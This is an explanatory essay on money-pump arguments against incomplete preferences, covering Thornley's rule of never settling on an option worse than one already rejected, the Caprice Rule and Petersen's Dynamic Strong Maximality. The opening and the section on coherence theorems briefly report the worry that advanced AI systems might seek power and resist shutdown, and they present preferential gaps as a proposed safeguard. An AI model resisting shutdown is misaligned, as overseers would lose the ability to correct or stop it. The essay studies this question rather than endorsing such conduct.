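# Avoiding money pumps with incomplete preferences by remembering rejected options

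## Preferential gaps and the trades that exploit them

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, rules out such preferences with an axiom called Completeness. The axiom has had critics since the theory took its modern form. One of the main arguments for it is that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. In a money pump, an agent's own preferences lead it through a series of offers to something worse than it could have kept. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, among others, answer that an agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Their answer matters for AI design because Thornley hopes that an agent with the right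 gaps in its preferences would have no reason to resist shutdown.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent ranks prospects. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome as a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A guaranteed holiday is a prospect, and so is a coin toss between a holiday and a bicycle.

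Decision theorists build the other attitudes out of a single relation, weak preference. Write X ≿ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". For any two prospects there are then two yes-or-no questions, whether X ≿ Y and whether Y ≿ X, and the answers can combine in four ways:

| | Y ≿ X holds | Y ≿ X fails |
|---|---|---|
| **X ≿ Y holds** | indifference (X ∼ Y) | strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
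| **X ≿ Y fails** | strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) | preferential gap (X ∥ Y) |

Completeness is the axiom that, for every X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It rules out the case in the bottom right cell, so a single preferential gap violates it.

One defence of Completeness is that an agent offered two options will end up with one of them, so it must have ranked them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) summarises this defence as "people, in the end, make choices", and notes that it did little to persuade some of the field's founders. Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness in 1954, and he, Robert Aumann and others argued against Completeness as a requirement of rationality. An agent that tosses a coin between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and the toss looks the same either way. Whether preferences are complete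 also depends on what one means by preference. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) distinguishes preference as a psychological state, which is naturally incomplete, from preference as economists infer it from choices, which is not.

A gap is also different from a comparison the agent has not yet made. For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank two prospects in a certain way if one were to compare them, so an agent has a gap only if it would still rank neither prospect at least as high as the other after comparing them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object to Completeness, as many do, on the grounds that finite minds cannot hold coherent preferences over infinitely many states of affairs. *Money-Pump Arguments* fairly replies that a pocket calculator does not store every sum but can work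 out each one on request, and an agent could satisfy Completeness in the same way. The harder cases are those where the agent has compared the prospects carefully and still has no ranking.

### The sweetening test

Indifference and preferential gaps are both symmetrical, and both leave the agent free to pick either option. They differ in how a small change to one option affects them. A sweetening of a prospect is a version of it that is certain to be a little better in something the agent cares about, and a souring is a version that is certain to be a little worse.

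An agent that cares only about money is indifferent between two jars that each hold ten dollars, and adding a dollar to the left jar makes the agent prefer it. In an example adapted from Thornley, which is used from here on, the agent can have a Fabergé egg or its own long-lost wedding album, each with some cash. With the same object, the agent prefers more cash, so egg+$10 ≻ egg+$9. But it has no preference between egg+$10 and album+$10, and an extra dollar on either side does not create one, so it also has no preference between egg+$11 and album+$10.

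That second fact rules out indifference. Suppose the agent were indifferent between egg+$10 and album+$10. Anything better than one of two equally good options should also be better than the other. The agent prefers egg+$11 to egg+$10, so it would also have to prefer egg+$11 to album+$10, which it does not. The agent must therefore have a preferential gap between egg+$10 and album+$10.

Philosophers have applied this test to more serious choices. Bales and colleagues imagine that your mother is in the path of a flood and your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one. You have no preference. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, which makes saving your father very slightly more attractive. Few people would think this settles the choice. Bales and colleagues also give a trivial example, in which someone with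 no preference between a picnic and bowling need not choose bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls the attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

The word "mild" matters because real gaps tend to have limits. Most owners of a wedding album would presumably trade it for an egg and ten million dollars. Gustafsson retells an example from Aumann that shows where the limits might lie. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. If their preferences were complete and changed smoothly, they would be indifferent at one exact probability. With a gap, there is a range of probabilities in which they prefer neither option. The gap between egg and album may have limits too, but the sums in that example are only a few dollars either way, far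 too small to reach them.

If any souring at all would break a gap, Gustafsson stipulates that the gap counts as indifference, since an agent with such gaps would be no easier to exploit than one with ordinary indifference. His one substantial assumption is that a gap that survives some souring on one side also survives some souring on the other. The example satisfies this assumption, since taking a dollar from the album changes as little as taking one from the egg.

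### What depends on Completeness

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent acts as if it attached a number, a utility, to every final outcome and ranked prospects by their average utility. Formally, there is a function u such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X and the sums run over all outcomes. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together guarantee that such a function exists. Completeness is the first. Transitivity adds that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Independence requires a strict preference between two prospects to survive when one mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both. By Continuity, if A is better than B and B better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between them is worse.

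Without Completeness, the construction fails because, as Bales and colleagues point out, real numbers are totally ordered. Whatever numbers one assigns to egg+$10 and album+$10, either one is larger or they are equal, and each possibility misdescribes an agent with a preferential gap between the two options. So no single utility function can represent the agent, and the standard theory cannot be used to advise it.

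*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* notes that incomplete preferences are usually represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Suppose the agent in the example has two, both of which value each dollar at 1. The first also values the egg at 1,000 and the album at 0, while the second reverses those two values. The agent weakly prefers X to Y when both functions give X at least as high a number as Y. It therefore prefers egg+$10 to egg+$9, because both functions give egg+$10 the higher number. It has a preferential gap between egg+$10 and album+$10, because the first function puts egg+$10 ahead by 1,000 and the second puts album+$10 ahead by the same amount.

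Gustafsson's case for the other axioms also depends partly on Completeness. He defends all four axioms with money pumps, though for Continuity he claims only something close to one. His argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his argument for the form of Independence that expected utility theory needs assumes both, and his argument for Continuity assumes the other three. *Money-Pump Arguments* does not list Completeness among the premises of its arguments against cyclic preferences or for a weaker form of Independence, which forbids only reversing a strict preference when both options are mixed with the same third option. Defeating the money pump for Completeness would therefore remove a good part of Gustafsson's support for expected utility theory, but cyclic preferences would remain as vulnerable to money pumps as before.

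### A pump in two trades

The money pump against preferential gaps needs only two offers. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson analyses it as the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent starts with egg+$10 and knows in advance every offer it will face.

```
Node 1: the agent holds egg+$10
  ├─ refuse ──> egg+$10
  └─ swap ────> Node 2: the agent holds album+$10
                  ├─ refuse ──> album+$10
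                  └─ swap ────> egg+$9
```

At node 1, the agent can swap egg+$10 for album+$10. It has a preferential gap between them, so swapping doesn't go against its preferences. At node 2, it can swap album+$10 for egg+$9. It has a gap here too, because a one-dollar difference isn't enough to make it prefer the album. If it swaps both times, it ends up with egg+$9, even though it strictly prefers the egg+$10 it started with and could have kept. Egg+$9 is therefore a dominated outcome, meaning one that the agent strictly disprefers to another it could have had.

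The two utility functions show how two swaps can be harmless individually but harmful together. The first swap raises utility on the function that ranks the album higher, and the second raises it on the function that ranks the egg higher. Together, the swaps lower utility on both functions, because both rank egg+$9 below egg+$10. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz drew attention to this structure in 2012 and took it to show that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson rejects that conclusion. He argues that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step, since an agent acts only at particular moments and cannot be guided by a prohibition that never applies at any of them.

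An exploiter can repeat these trades. The agent could swap egg+$9 for album+$9, then album+$9 for egg+$8, and after twenty swaps it would hold the egg and no cash. Bales and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent swaps its first good for a second, pays ten cents to upgrade the second, and swaps the upgraded version back for the first. It then has its original good and ten cents less, and can start over. The agent has a positive reason to buy the upgrade, but it makes the other two trades only because it has no reason to refuse them.

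### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

How bad a money pump is for the agent depends on whether the agent can use foresight to avoid it. The standard form of foresight is backward induction, in which the agent starts from the last decision it might face, predicts what it would choose there, and treats earlier decisions as choices between the predicted results.

Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who has cyclic preferences, illustrates the method. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. In the classic pump, the drinker starts with one lump and is offered three swaps in turn: one lump for three, three for two, and two for one at a small charge. A drinker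 who considered each offer separately would accept them all and pay to end up with one lump again. With backward induction, the drinker predicts that they would accept the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between three lumps and one lump with the charge. The drinker therefore refuses the second offer, keeps three lumps and pays nothing.

However, the exploiter can rearrange the offers. In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker may first pay the charge and keep one lump, with no further offers. If the drinker refuses, the exploiter offers two lumps for one, and if the drinker refuses again, three for one. At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps. At the second, the drinker would take two lumps, preferring them to the three that would follow. The first decision is therefore between one lump minus a small charge and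 two lumps. The drinker prefers the former and pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the single lump for free. This is a forcing pump, meaning that the agent's preferences require the losing choice at every step it takes.

Now try backward induction on the egg and the album. At node 2 the agent has a gap between album+$10 and egg+$9, so it cannot predict from its preferences which of them it would choose. At node 1 it knows only that a swap leads to something it does not disprefer to egg+$10, or else to something it does. Its preferences do not require the losing choice at either node, and do not exclude it. Gustafsson, who introduced the distinction with Nicolas Espinoza in 2010, calls such a pump non-forcing. (Strictly, he says that when there is a gap each choice is "not irrational" rather than "permitted", and adds that the difference does not matter to the argument.)

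An exploiter can't rely on these trades for profit. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each gap. Half the time it refuses the first swap and no trade occurs. A quarter of the time it swaps twice and the exploiter gains a dollar. In the remaining quarter it swaps once and keeps the album. The exploiter has then traded an album for an egg, which may well be a bad deal, and the agent has not acted against its own interest in that case either.

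The agent runs a one-in-four risk of a dominated outcome each time, so over ten separate encounters its chance of at least one such loss is about 94 per cent. This can happen without an exploiter, if the agent's options happen to arise in the wrong order. Gustafsson therefore goes beyond the non-forcing pump. He places the mistake at node 1, in the first swap, and constructs a longer, forcing pump against agents careful enough to avoid that mistake. His case for both depends on the premise that egg+$10 should no longer count once it is gone. Thornley places the mistake at node 2, because the agent has already turned down egg+$10 and so should not accept egg+$9.

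## The rule: choose nothing worse than an option already turned down

In the two-trade pump, the agent avoids the loss if it refuses egg+$9 at node 2. By its own standards, it is no worse off for refusing, since it has no preference between egg+$9 and the album+$10 it keeps. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, generalizes this refusal into a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Some commenters on LessWrong, where Thornley posted the essay, found cases that the policy handles badly.

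### The policy and its later wordings

Thornley phrases the policy as a first-person resolution: "if I previously turned down some option X ...". We can call this the rejected-option rule. The agent follows it in every choice, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the agent.

In a later exchange, Thornley replaced "choose" with "settle on". The change matters when an agent has to take a worse option temporarily to reach a better one. Suppose the agent has swapped album+$10 for egg+$10. It can now swap egg+$10 for album+$9, and it knows that it could then swap album+$9 for egg+$12. Album+$9 is worse than the album+$10 it turned down, so an agent that never chooses such an option must refuse the swap. It then ends with egg+$10, which is dominated by the egg+$12 it could have had. An agent that refuses only to settle on such options can take album+$9 and then trade it for egg+$12.

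The benefit of this freedom depends on how well the agent predicts later offers. If the offer of egg+$12 never comes, the agent is left with album+$9 after turning down album+$10. An agent that can't count on further offers should treat anything it takes as something it may have to keep, so the new wording doesn't change which options it can choose.

One commenter raised a problem that arises when an agent learns the result of a lottery between choices, illustrated here with added figures. An agent that cares only about its average winnings can have one of two lottery tickets. The red ticket pays $0 or $10 on a coin toss, and the blue ticket pays $1 or $11 on a separate toss. The agent takes the blue ticket, loses the toss and gets $1. Before the red ticket's coin is tossed, someone offers to exchange that dollar for the red ticket, less a fifty-cent fee. Even after the fee, the ticket is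 worth $4.50 on average. But the agent has already turned down the red ticket without a fee, which is better than the red ticket with one, so the policy as first worded requires it to keep the dollar. Thornley agreed that this was wrong, and restricted the policy to cases where "no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime".

Read literally, the restriction exempts too many choices from the rule. Between the agent's two swaps, an exploiter could toss a coin whose result has no bearing on the egg or the album, and the agent would then be free to take egg+$9. The exception should apply only when the agent learns something that changes how good the options are. The agent learns nothing like that in the egg and album trades, so the unrestricted rule is enough for them.

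### Running the rule on five offers

To apply the rule, the agent keeps a list of rejected options, which starts out empty. At each choice it goes through four steps:

1. It lists the options now open, including keeping what it holds if it can.
2. It strikes out every option that it strictly disprefers to something on the rejected list.
3. Among the options left, it discards any that it strictly disprefers to another. If more than one remains, it picks arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin.
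4. It adds every open option that it did not take to the rejected list, including its old holding if it traded that away.

Suppose the agent starts with egg+$10 and receives five offers in a fixed order, whatever it holds. The table shows a run in which the agent tosses the coin twice and swaps both times as a result.

| Offer | What the agent does | Holding afterwards | Rejected list afterwards |
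|---|---|---|---|
| 1. album+$10 | has no preference, tosses, swaps | album+$10 | egg+$10 |
| 2. egg+$9 | strikes it out because of egg+$10 | album+$10 | egg+$10, egg+$9 |
| 3. album+$11 | prefers it, swaps | album+$11 | egg+$10, egg+$9, album+$10 |
| 4. egg+$10 | has no preference, tosses, swaps | egg+$10 | egg+$10, egg+$9, album+$10, album+$11 |
| 5. album+$10 | strikes it out because of album+$11 | egg+$10 | no change |

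The second offer is the losing trade from the original pump, and the agent refuses it. At the fourth offer the agent takes back egg+$10, which it gave up at the start. The rule allows this because egg+$10 is no worse than itself. Without the list, the agent might accept the fifth offer, since it has no preference between egg+$10 and album+$10, and it would then have a dollar less than the album+$11 it has just given up. An agent that kept no list and tossed a fair coin whenever it had no preference would end with album+$10 with probability 11/32. An agent that follows the rule always ends with egg+$10 or album+$11.

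The agent in the table didn't need to know what was coming. The same is true of any series of offers in which it can always keep what it holds, provided its strict preferences are transitive. The reason is that nothing on its list is ever better than its current holding:

- At the start, the list is empty.
- When the agent swaps, it takes something that it has not struck out and does not like less than its old holding. Nothing on the longer list is therefore better than the new holding.
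- When the agent refuses an offer, the offer was not better than its holding. If it had been, the agent would have taken it unless something on the list was better still, and that thing would also have been better than the holding.

So the agent never has to strike out its own holding, and never has to refuse something it prefers.

### What counts as turned down

Thornley's essay doesn't define "turned down". The table contains the two simple cases, refusing an offer and trading away something the agent has. An agent can also turn down an option by choosing something that makes that option unavailable. Suppose two auctions start at the same time, and the agent knows it could get egg+$10 at one and album+$10 at the other. If it goes to the album auction, it has turned down egg+$10 even though nobody offered it. If the auctioneer then offers egg+$9 in place of the album, the agent should refuse.

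The agent can list only options it knew it could have. It should also list each prospect exactly as it stood. An agent that passes up a one-in-a-hundred chance of egg+$10 has turned down that chance rather than egg+$10 itself, so it may still accept egg+$9 later.

Options that other people take away should not count as turned down. Suppose a thief steals egg+$10 and a dealer then offers the agent egg+$9 as a gift. If the stolen prospect were on the list of rejected options, the agent would rule out the gift, even though its only alternative is to have nothing. One commenter on Thornley's essay illustrated a related limit by noting that a sheep can't turn down being eaten by wolves. The rule guides only the agent's own choices, so it doesn't protect the agent from someone who takes what it has by force.

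The word "previously" in the policy also matters. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to its current holding. Such an agent needs no list of rejected options, and it avoids the original money pump by refusing the first swap. Thornley objects that it can miss improvements. Suppose that swapping egg+$10 for album+$10 would lead to an offer of egg+$11. Wentworth's agent refuses the swap because it doesn't strictly prefer album+$10, so it never gets the chance to take egg+$11.

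But an agent following Thornley's original policy can make the same mistake. It has no preference between egg+$10 and album+$10, so it may refuse the swap. The policy allows this because the agent has not already turned down egg+$11. It gives up egg+$11 by the same choice that leaves it with egg+$10. The essay's claim that the policy makes an agent immune to all money pumps for Completeness is therefore too strong. Thornley later added a matching policy about the future, under which the agent does not settle on anything it likes less than an option it can still reach. He derives both policies from the Caprice Rule, which applies to whole sequences of trades.

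### Why the rule does not conflict with strict preferences

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent take the option it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason by backward induction.

Take a case in which the agent can have A now or go on to a choice between B and C, and suppose it goes on. It foresaw where this would lead, and it would not have gone on if it liked both B and C less than A. So at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose that the rule and the agent's preferences conflict at the later choice. The agent has to refuse B because it likes B less than A, and it therefore has to take C, although it prefers B to C. By transitivity,

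A ≻ B and B ≻ C together imply A ≻ C.

Both B and C are then worse than A, which contradicts the starting point. So the conflict cannot arise.

The argument also works with more than two options at the later choice. Suppose the agent rules out B because it turned down R earlier and prefers R to B. If it prefers B to C, then it also prefers R to C, so it rules out C too. Transitivity alone therefore ensures that the agent never rules out an option it prefers to one it keeps. The only remaining danger is a choice where the agent rules out every option. It should be able to avoid such choices if it knows what it will be offered and reasons backwards from those offers.

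In a longer sequence, the agent also needs to apply the rule when it predicts its own later choices. Suppose it can take egg+$10 now. If it declines, it can take album+$10, and if it declines that too, it must choose between egg+$9 and album+$9. An agent that consults only its preferences might decline twice, because it doesn't prefer egg+$10 to album+$10, or album+$10 to egg+$9. It would then have turned down something better than each remaining option. An agent that also applies the rule to its predictions can see, after declining egg+$10, that neither final option would be acceptable, so it takes album+$10. Thornley says his proof is easy to generalise to trees with more outcomes. Generalising it to trees with more stages requires this kind of prediction.

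The proof covers only strict preferences. When the agent has a preferential gap between two options, it could choose either without the rule, but the rule often permits only one.

### When the agent strikes out everything

An agent without foresight can end up with no option that the rule allows. For example, an agent swaps egg+$10 for album+$10 and then album+$10 for a vase, with no preference between any two of these. The dealer unexpectedly takes the vase back and says the agent must choose between egg+$9 and album+$9. The rule forbids egg+$9 because the agent turned down egg+$10, and it forbids album+$9 because the agent turned down album+$10. The guarantee for the five-offer example does not apply here, because the agent can no longer keep what it holds.

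Thornley discusses a similar surprise in the comments. In terms of the egg example, an agent passes up egg+$10 because it expects to choose later between egg+$9 and egg+$11, but the options turn out to be egg+$9 and egg+$8. Thornley assumes that the agent takes egg+$9, so in effect it ignores the rule and chooses by preference.

Another commenter proposed making this the normal order, with the agent applying its preferences first and using the rule only on the options that are left. This solves the lottery ticket case, because the agent prefers the red ticket to its dollar and never has to apply the rule. It doesn't solve the vase case, because the agent has no preference between egg+$9 and album+$9, so both options are left and the rule then excludes both.

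If the agent has struck out every option, it therefore needs to fall back on choosing from all the open options by preference, and arbitrarily where its preferences don't decide. It must also revise its list. Suppose it takes egg+$9 without revising the list. Someone offers it album+$9, and it strikes out both the offer and its own holding. It falls back on its preferences, which allow the swap. Someone then offers egg+$8 for the album, and the agent swaps again for the same reason. It has gone from egg+$9 to egg+$8, so it is being money-pumped again.

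The agent can prevent this by deleting from the list anything it strictly prefers to the option it has just taken. After taking egg+$9, it deletes egg+$10 but keeps album+$10. If someone then offers album+$9, the agent turns it down, because album+$10 is better, and keeps egg+$9. From then on, nothing on its list is better than what it holds, so it is safe again in any series of offers where it can keep what it has.

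The agent still loses a dollar. Thornley thinks this happens because of what the agent did not know, and that its preferences need not be at fault. An agent indifferent between egg+$10, album+$10 and the vase could have made the same two swaps and lost the same dollar.

Complete preferences can sometimes help an agent without foresight, though, as a case from one commenter suggests. The agent first chooses between egg+$9 and album+$9. If it takes egg+$9, it next chooses between egg+$10 and album+$9. If it takes album+$9, it next chooses between album+$10 and egg+$9. An agent that is indifferent between egg and album always ends with ten dollars, because it prefers whichever option has the extra dollar. An agent with a gap between them might take egg+$9 and then swap it for album+$9. If it had known all the offers from the start, it would have listed album+$10 as turned down when it took egg+$9,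 and would now rule out album+$9. Without that knowledge, it has nothing on its list that rules out album+$9. Thornley wrote in the comments that he had become less convinced that knowing trades in advance was a reasonable assumption for predicting how advanced AI will behave.

### Whether money pumps will make AI preferences complete

Thornley's essay disputes an argument that AI safety researchers had discussed for about fifteen years. Proponents of the argument claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. They expect advanced AI systems not to pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems will act as expected utility maximisers. Writers often add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley replies that no such coherence theorem exists.

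He checks the results that people usually cite:

- The expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, along with the related theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey, shows that agents who satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximised expected utility. None of these theorems mentions dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. They concern beliefs, as does Cox's theorem, and they put no constraint on preferences.
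- The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes from the outset that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which work only if the agent does not follow something like the rejected-option rule. Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences has good reason to follow it. He concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences or to maximise expected utility. AI systems might still have complete preferences for some other reason.

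Many commenters objected to the title, since they would call the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem. That is a fair point about terminology, but the argument still needs a theorem linking departures from expected utility to dominated strategies. One commenter offered to complete such a theorem by having an exploiter swap any two goods between which the agent has no preference, in whichever direction the pump requires. That works only if the agent ignores its earlier trades. Wentworth later presented a theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) for a simplified world in which every action has one certain result and the values concern the state at a final time. Thornley denies a much broader claim, about every agent that fails to maximise expected utility.

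A more damaging reply challenged Thornley's statement that Completeness "doesn't come for free". The commenter said that he had really shown this about avoiding dominated strategies. An agent can avoid them by having complete preferences, or it can keep its gaps and rely on known offers, backward induction and a policy that it never abandons. Thornley accepted this. The commenter also suspected that expected utility maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent that developers would tend to produce unintentionally, and Thornley said that this could well be right. He claims that money pumps won't turn an agent that already has gaps into an expected utility maximiser. How easily training would produce such an agent is a separate question, which the essay does not answer.

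Another commenter remarked that agents are dominated when they "forego free money", as well as when someone pumps money out of them. Others asked how this applied to Thornley's agent, and one noted that an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana would still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. That answers the cruder version of the complaint. But an agent that keeps egg+$10 when egg+$11 is two swaps away does pass up a free dollar, and Thornley's original policy allows this. The criticism therefore holds against that policy, and he needs the added policy about future options to answer it.

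The reply Thornley was least able to dismiss came from a commenter, who argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a long enough memory of rejected options would look, from the outside, just like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley conceded that after a wide enough variety of decisions the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen.

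## Choosing whole plans instead of single trades

Remembering rejected options doesn't help an agent notice a later gain. In the single-sweetening pump, for example, the agent can keep egg+$10 and miss out on egg+$11. This pump has the same structure as the two-trade pump, except that the last offer is a dollar better than the agent's starting point instead of a dollar worse.

```
Node 1: the agent holds egg+$10
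  ├─ refuse ──> egg+$10
  └─ swap ────> Node 2: the agent holds album+$10
                  ├─ refuse ──> album+$10
                  └─ swap ────> egg+$11
```

An agent that refuses at node 1 keeps egg+$10, which is dominated here. If it tosses a fair coin at each gap, it ends up with egg+$10 half the time, whereas in the original pump the same agent ends up with egg+$9 only a quarter of the time.

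Ordinary backward induction doesn't solve the problem, because the gap at node 2 again keeps the agent from predicting its own choice. But at node 1 the agent can treat the two swaps as a single plan that ends in egg+$11, and compare that plan with making neither swap. Thornley and Petersen both base their rules on comparisons of this kind.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule in an exchange with Wentworth. Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell had argued that agents with incomplete preferences gain by committing themselves in advance to certain trades, and that such commitments fill in the gaps. Thornley replied that they had considered only an agent that refuses every trade that lowers any one of its utility functions. An agent can get the same gain without any commitment if it follows this rule:

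- Reject a sequence of trades with result X if another available sequence has a result Y that every utility function ranks at least as high as X, and at least one ranks higher.
- Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

The table shows how the rule applies to both pumps, using the agent's two utility functions. The first function favours the egg by 1,000, and the second favours the album.

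| Pump | Trades | Result | First function | Second function | Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | refuse | egg+$10 | 1,010 | 10 | allows |
| Souring | swap, refuse | album+$10 | 10 | 1,010 | allows |
| Souring | swap, swap | egg+$9 | 1,009 | 9 | rejects |
| Sweetening | refuse | egg+$10 | 1,010 | 10 | rejects |
| Sweetening | swap, refuse | album+$10 | 10 | 1,010 | allows |
| Sweetening | swap, swap | egg+$11 | 1,011 | 11 | allows |

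In the sweetening pump, the agent always makes the first swap, although it has no preference between the egg+$10 it gives up and the album+$10 it receives. It then tosses a coin at node 2.

The Caprice Rule implies the rejected-option rule. Suppose the agent has turned down Y and strictly prefers Y to X. For an agent with a set of utility functions, that means every function ranks Y at least as high as X and at least one ranks it higher. The agent could turn Y down only if some available sequence of trades led to it. The Caprice Rule therefore rejects every sequence that ends in X, so the agent never settles on X. The same argument works when the agent can still reach Y, which gives Thornley's matching policy about the future.

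The argument assumes that the agent compares whole sequences of trades from the start. If the agent compared only the trades still ahead of it at node 2 of the souring pump, its options would be album+$10 and egg+$9. Neither beats the other on both functions, so the rule would let it take egg+$9.

Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. He suspected that the rule works mainly because small decision trees are a poor model of real environments. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. The agent works out what it would do if it received a given offer, weights the outcomes by their probabilities, and compares the resulting lotteries.

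Suppose the agent in the example thinks there is an even chance that the offer of egg+$11 will follow the first swap, and it would accept that offer. Swapping then gives it an even chance of ending up with egg+$11 or album+$10, which has an expected value of 510.5 on each function. Keeping egg+$10 scores 1,010 on the first function and 10 on the second. Neither option scores higher on both functions, so the agent may keep egg+$10. The rule requires the swap only if the chance of the second offer is at least 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. Below that, the risk of being left with the album outweighs the extra dollar on the function that ranks the egg higher, and an agent that refuses to swap is no longer passing up a sure gain.

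### Plans and strong maximality

Petersen worked out a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He applies it to decision trees with three kinds of node. The agent acts at choice nodes, chance decides what happens at natural nodes, and terminal nodes fix the outcome. A plan must cover every situation that can arise while the agent follows it. If the dealer might offer egg+$9 after a swap, for example, the plan must include the agent's response, as in "swap, and if the dealer then offers egg+$9, refuse".

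To decide which plans are acceptable, Petersen starts from a test that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed for choosing among options, called strong maximality. The agent applies it in three steps:

1. It drops every option that it strictly disprefers to another.
2. It drops every remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to drop.

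Maximality, the usual test for agents with incomplete preferences, stops after the first step. Strong maximality's extra steps matter only for agents whose preferences are not transitive. Suppose a collector can compare two paintings only if they were painted within about twenty years of each other. He prefers a canvas from 1880 to one from 1900, thinks the 1900 canvas is exactly as good as one from 1920, and can't compare the 1880 and 1920 canvases. If he is offered all three, maximality rules out only the 1900 canvas. Strong maximality also rules out the 1920 canvas, because he thinks it is exactly as good as the 1900 one.

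Strong maximality requires only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity and named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The coffee drinker's cyclic preferences violate this condition, while the collector's preferences satisfy it. Bradley showed that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent.

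The egg and album agent has transitive preferences. If it considered X exactly as good as Y and preferred Z to Y, it would also prefer Z to X, and the first step would already have removed X. So for this agent, a plan is strongly maximal whenever the agent doesn't strictly prefer the result of any other available plan.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality alone doesn't prevent the loss in the souring pump. At node 2, album+$10 and egg+$9 are both strongly maximal, because nothing better than either is still available. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) adds a condition about the past. An agent may follow a plan if the plan is strongly maximal now and "no other such plan was previously more choiceworthy".

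"More choiceworthy" can't just mean that the agent used to prefer the other plan. At node 2, the only other plan ends in album+$10, and the agent has never preferred album+$10 to egg+$9. The two plans differed at node 1 in another way. The plan ending in album+$10 was acceptable there, and the plan ending in egg+$9 was not, because the agent could still have kept egg+$10. To get the result that Petersen claims, the second condition has to compare the plans in this respect. If M(n) is the set of plans that are strongly maximal at node n, the agent may follow plan p at n when

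(a) p ∈ M(n), and

(b) no plan q in M(n) belonged to M(m) at an earlier node m where p did not.

The second condition only breaks ties between plans that pass the first, so DSM never requires an agent to act against its preferences at the time. DSM also always leaves the agent at least one plan when the agent knows the whole tree and the tree involves no chance. There, a plan that is acceptable at one node stays acceptable while the agent can still follow it, because losing alternatives never makes a plan worse by comparison. The plans that pass the first condition therefore differ only in how early they became acceptable, and the agent keeps those that became acceptable earliest.

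In both pumps, the agent can end with the same outcomes as under the Caprice Rule. In the souring pump, the agent may keep egg+$10 at node 1 or swap, planning to keep album+$10. If it swaps, condition (b) rules out egg+$9 at node 2, so it can end only with egg+$10 or album+$10. In the sweetening pump, condition (a) rules out refusing at node 1 because egg+$11 is available. Both plans that remain at node 2 were acceptable from the start, so condition (b) excludes neither, and the agent can end with album+$10 or egg+$11.

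Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends a similar view of rational choice using a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. He argues that such a person can choose rationally over time, but that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than theorists usually assume. Under DSM, for example, the agent at node 2 of the souring pump isn't permitted to take egg+$9, even though it prefers none of the remaining options to egg+$9.

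The rule is meant to make an agent what Petersen calls unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Opportunism implies unexploitability and is harder to achieve.

### Agents that replan at every step

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should use its knowledge of the future, so Petersen tests the rule on several kinds of agent. A revised paper gives exact statements and proofs of most of his results, but he notes in his post that he did not update most of the post's main text to match. The arguments below are therefore outlines, and some of the examples are new.

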